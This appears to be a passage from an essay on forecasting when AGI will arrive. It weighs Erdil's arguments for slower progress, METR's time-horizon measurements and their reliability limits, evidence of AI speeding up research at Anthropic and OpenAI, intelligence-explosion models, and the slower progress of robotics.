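If the trend lasts, even a huge difference in the task length required for AGI changes its forecast date by only a few years. Someone who expects AGI to take decades therefore has to believe that the trend will slow, or that AGI requires something the horizon doesn't measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest a nearer milestone for planners. They say the assumptions behind long timelines would need revision once AI systems can complete multi-week software projects without help, or do more than half of AI research.

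### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made one of the most detailed arguments for slower progress in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He expected every job that people can do from home to be fully automated in about 20 years, and gave a 30 per cent chance of this happening within ten.

He preferred revenue to test scores because no test measures how close AI is to doing all remote work. American workers in jobs they could do from home earned about $7.4 trillion a year. He scaled this up to the world, allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere, and got roughly $20 trillion. He calculated that the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing by the same percentage each year.

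Erdil doubted that it would. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom boom. Nvidia's revenue since early 2023 had risen by roughly the same dollar amount each quarter, so its percentage growth was already falling. His central forecast assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30 per cent with each doubling.

This slowdown hasn't appeared yet. Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) that Nvidia's revenue had more than doubled in a year. Revenue is now running at $385 billion a year and would need to double 5.7 more times to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would get there in early 2032. If the next doubling takes a year and each later one takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, as Erdil's assumption implies, reaching $20 trillion will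 take about 16 years. One more year of fast growth doesn't refute Erdil, because internet revenue kept doubling for ten years before it slowed.

He also expected AI systems to need a lot of computing power to replace people. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at about a thousandfold for translation and less than tenfold for research tasks that take many steps. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox. Machines easily beat people at arithmetic because evolution has had little time to make people good at it, but machines have a much smaller advantage in skills that evolution has refined.

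Erdil therefore guessed that AI would overtake human work in economic importance when its total computing power passed that of all human brains. In late 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together do about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, which by his estimate matched only four million brains. He calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year might buy ten times the computing power of all the brains in the world. Like Cotra's biological anchors, this calculation assumes that AI needs as much computation as a brain, which may not be true.

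### Hanson's extrapolation

The economist Robin Hanson used a simpler method in 2012. He asked AI experts how far the field had progressed towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years, then extended that pace into the future. If an expert said the field had covered a tenth of the distance, the rest would take another 180 years. Hanson forecast that reaching human-level ability would take a century or longer.

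In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil argues that this method works well for tasks AI can already do a little, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. He reproduces computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 list of AI's abilities, which doesn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions about a text. All of these had become important by 2025. Someone in 2016 who expected only better versions of the listed abilities would have missed most of what happened next.

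The criticism also applies to METR's chart, which begins with tasks that language models could already do. A steady trend on those tasks can't show when AI will acquire an ability it lacks, such as the judgement missing from the latest models METR tested. That ability might appear within a year or take decades.

For such abilities, Erdil suggests estimating how much computation engineers would need to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. He puts the upper limit at 10<sup>45</sup> operations, based on how much computation evolution could have done, and thinks researchers have used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> so far. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten in between, a thousandfold increase in computation by 2030 gives a roughly 20 per cent chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10 per cent because the model could be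 wrong, then adds that the chance should be higher because companies can make up for a poor algorithm with more computing power.

This is no less speculative than Hanson's method. Erdil wrote it only seven weeks before his argument for multi-decade timelines, but the two are compatible, because a forecaster can give human-level AI a real chance of arriving by 2030 and still think it will probably take much longer.

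### Benchmarks and real work

A long time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that an AI system can do a job. METR gives workers and AI systems self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people, vague goals and knowledge that an employee has built up over years. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours. It also found that AI systems score much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it.

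Reliability is a further problem, since a system that fails half the time is often useless. METR's estimate of the time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success but only about three hours at 80 per cent. If we take the first figure as exactly 16 hours and fit the curve to both, the horizon at 99 per cent is less than four minutes. This is only a rough guide, because METR says measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. But it shows that the tasks a system can reliably complete can be far shorter than those it completes half the time.

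Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the system for those tasks, even though its average success rate across all the tasks was only about half.

Ramez Naam compares METR's results with OpenAI's internal records in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion. When OpenAI's researchers gave its models tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. Naam estimates that their 80 per cent horizon on real research was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. By his estimate, it was no longer in July than over the whole period.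 Epoch's rule of thumb implied a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks, 16 times as long.

Naam admits that the two sets of tasks differ, so the ratio makes the comparison look more precise than it is. Researchers may also give a better model harder work, which would hold down its success rate. Still, the gap is too large to ignore. In a November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

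OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13 per cent of those that would take four to eight. By the autumn the shares were 46 and 35 per cent. By then the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time had at least roughly doubled in about seven months.

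This suggests that the agents' ability to do real research is growing quickly while their reliability lags behind. The average also combines very different kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could affect the trend in either direction.

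### Investment and speed of testing

AI developers can test and copy their products far faster than the makers of artificial organs could, and they have far more money. Nvidia's quarterly revenue is now more than 500 times the roughly $180 million the US government had spent on the artificial heart by 1979, though a dollar was worth several times more in the 1970s.

Both advantages are consistent with the rapid progress measured, although Singh and colleagues found little link between effort and improvement rates across technologies. Fast testing helps less with work whose quality may take months to judge, such as business advice.

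### How much AI helps to build AI

Unlike an artificial heart, AI could also speed up its own development. If better AI makes researchers more productive, they can build the next system sooner, and forecasts based on past rates of progress will be too low. The evidence for this has changed quickly.

In early 2025, a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools. A February update (METR, 2026) estimated that programmers from the original trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the true benefit could be much larger, because the tasks and programmers that gained most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

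A later estimate used code output at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company reported that each contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that a line of code was as useful as before and concluded that AI coding tools had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves, though some of his colleagues disagree.

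Under a common economic formula, eight times as much code could produce a much smaller gain in research output. If coding accounts for a share *s* of the value of research and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8<sup>*s*</sup>, which is 2 if *s* is a third and 2.8 if it is half. If AI-written code is twice as wordy, the true increase in code is only fourfold, and these factors fall to 1.6 and 2.

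The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

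If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI adds about ten months of progress at the old pace to each year. METR considers the doubling very uncertain and gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. At the lower end, AI would add only about three months.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if the data include unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal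 polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

People still do the most important parts of the work. OpenAI's researchers told the company that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came mostly from people. Yet when OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team or 30 per cent of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the agents do more than save a little typing.

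### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a better one faster than the last one did, until progress becomes extremely rapid. Naam argued in September that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He saw no clear case of AI doing AI research from start to finish without people.

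A simple model illustrates his estimate. Suppose each gain in AI ability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink and add up to 1/(1 − *r*) times the original. Feedback that is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has an *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so it adds only 11 to 25 per cent to progress.

METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests stronger feedback, though not necessarily enough for an explosion. The timeline could shorten a lot even without one. If research stays twice as fast, someone who thought AGI was 20 years away at the old pace should expect it in 10.

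Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* says the main dispute is whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each additional unit of AI progress has required more research spending, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved suddenly once it could practise on problems whose answers a computer could check. He calculates that an automated researcher working at ten times human speed, without nights or weekends off, would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human.

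Erdil replies that researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so fifty times as many ideas would help much less if a company could test only twice as many. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks at Anthropic in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

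### Robots

Nobody has a record for robots as useful as METR's for software. In March 2025 Erdil wrote that robotics had no high-quality benchmarks, and that existing systems would score very poorly on them if it did. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields outside its main tasks, but it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. We therefore can't use a doubling time for programming to predict when a robot will be able to clean a kitchen.

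The order in which AI has gained skills suggests that physical work is harder for it than intellectual work. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* notes that AI affected mathematicians before truck drivers, which few people had expected. A model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, at a time when slightly more Americans drove long-distance trucks than a decade earlier. Employment is a poor measure of what robots can do, because regulation and cost also keep drivers in their jobs. But Moravec's paradox predicts the same order, since evolution has refined movement and perception for far longer than mathematical ability.

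Robots also lack some of the advantages that made progress in text and code so fast. Developers could train language models on an enormous amount of existing writing, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel as they handle objects. While a program can attempt a coding problem thousands of times in an hour, a robot practising with real dishes is limited by the speed of its movements, and someone has to replace what it breaks. Robots can practise much faster in simulation, but a skill learned there may fail when a real object bends or slips unexpectedly.

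Better AI could still speed up robotics considerably, because software is part of what limits today's robots. Their motors and batteries would improve more slowly, but that would delay AGI only under definitions that require physical work, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's.
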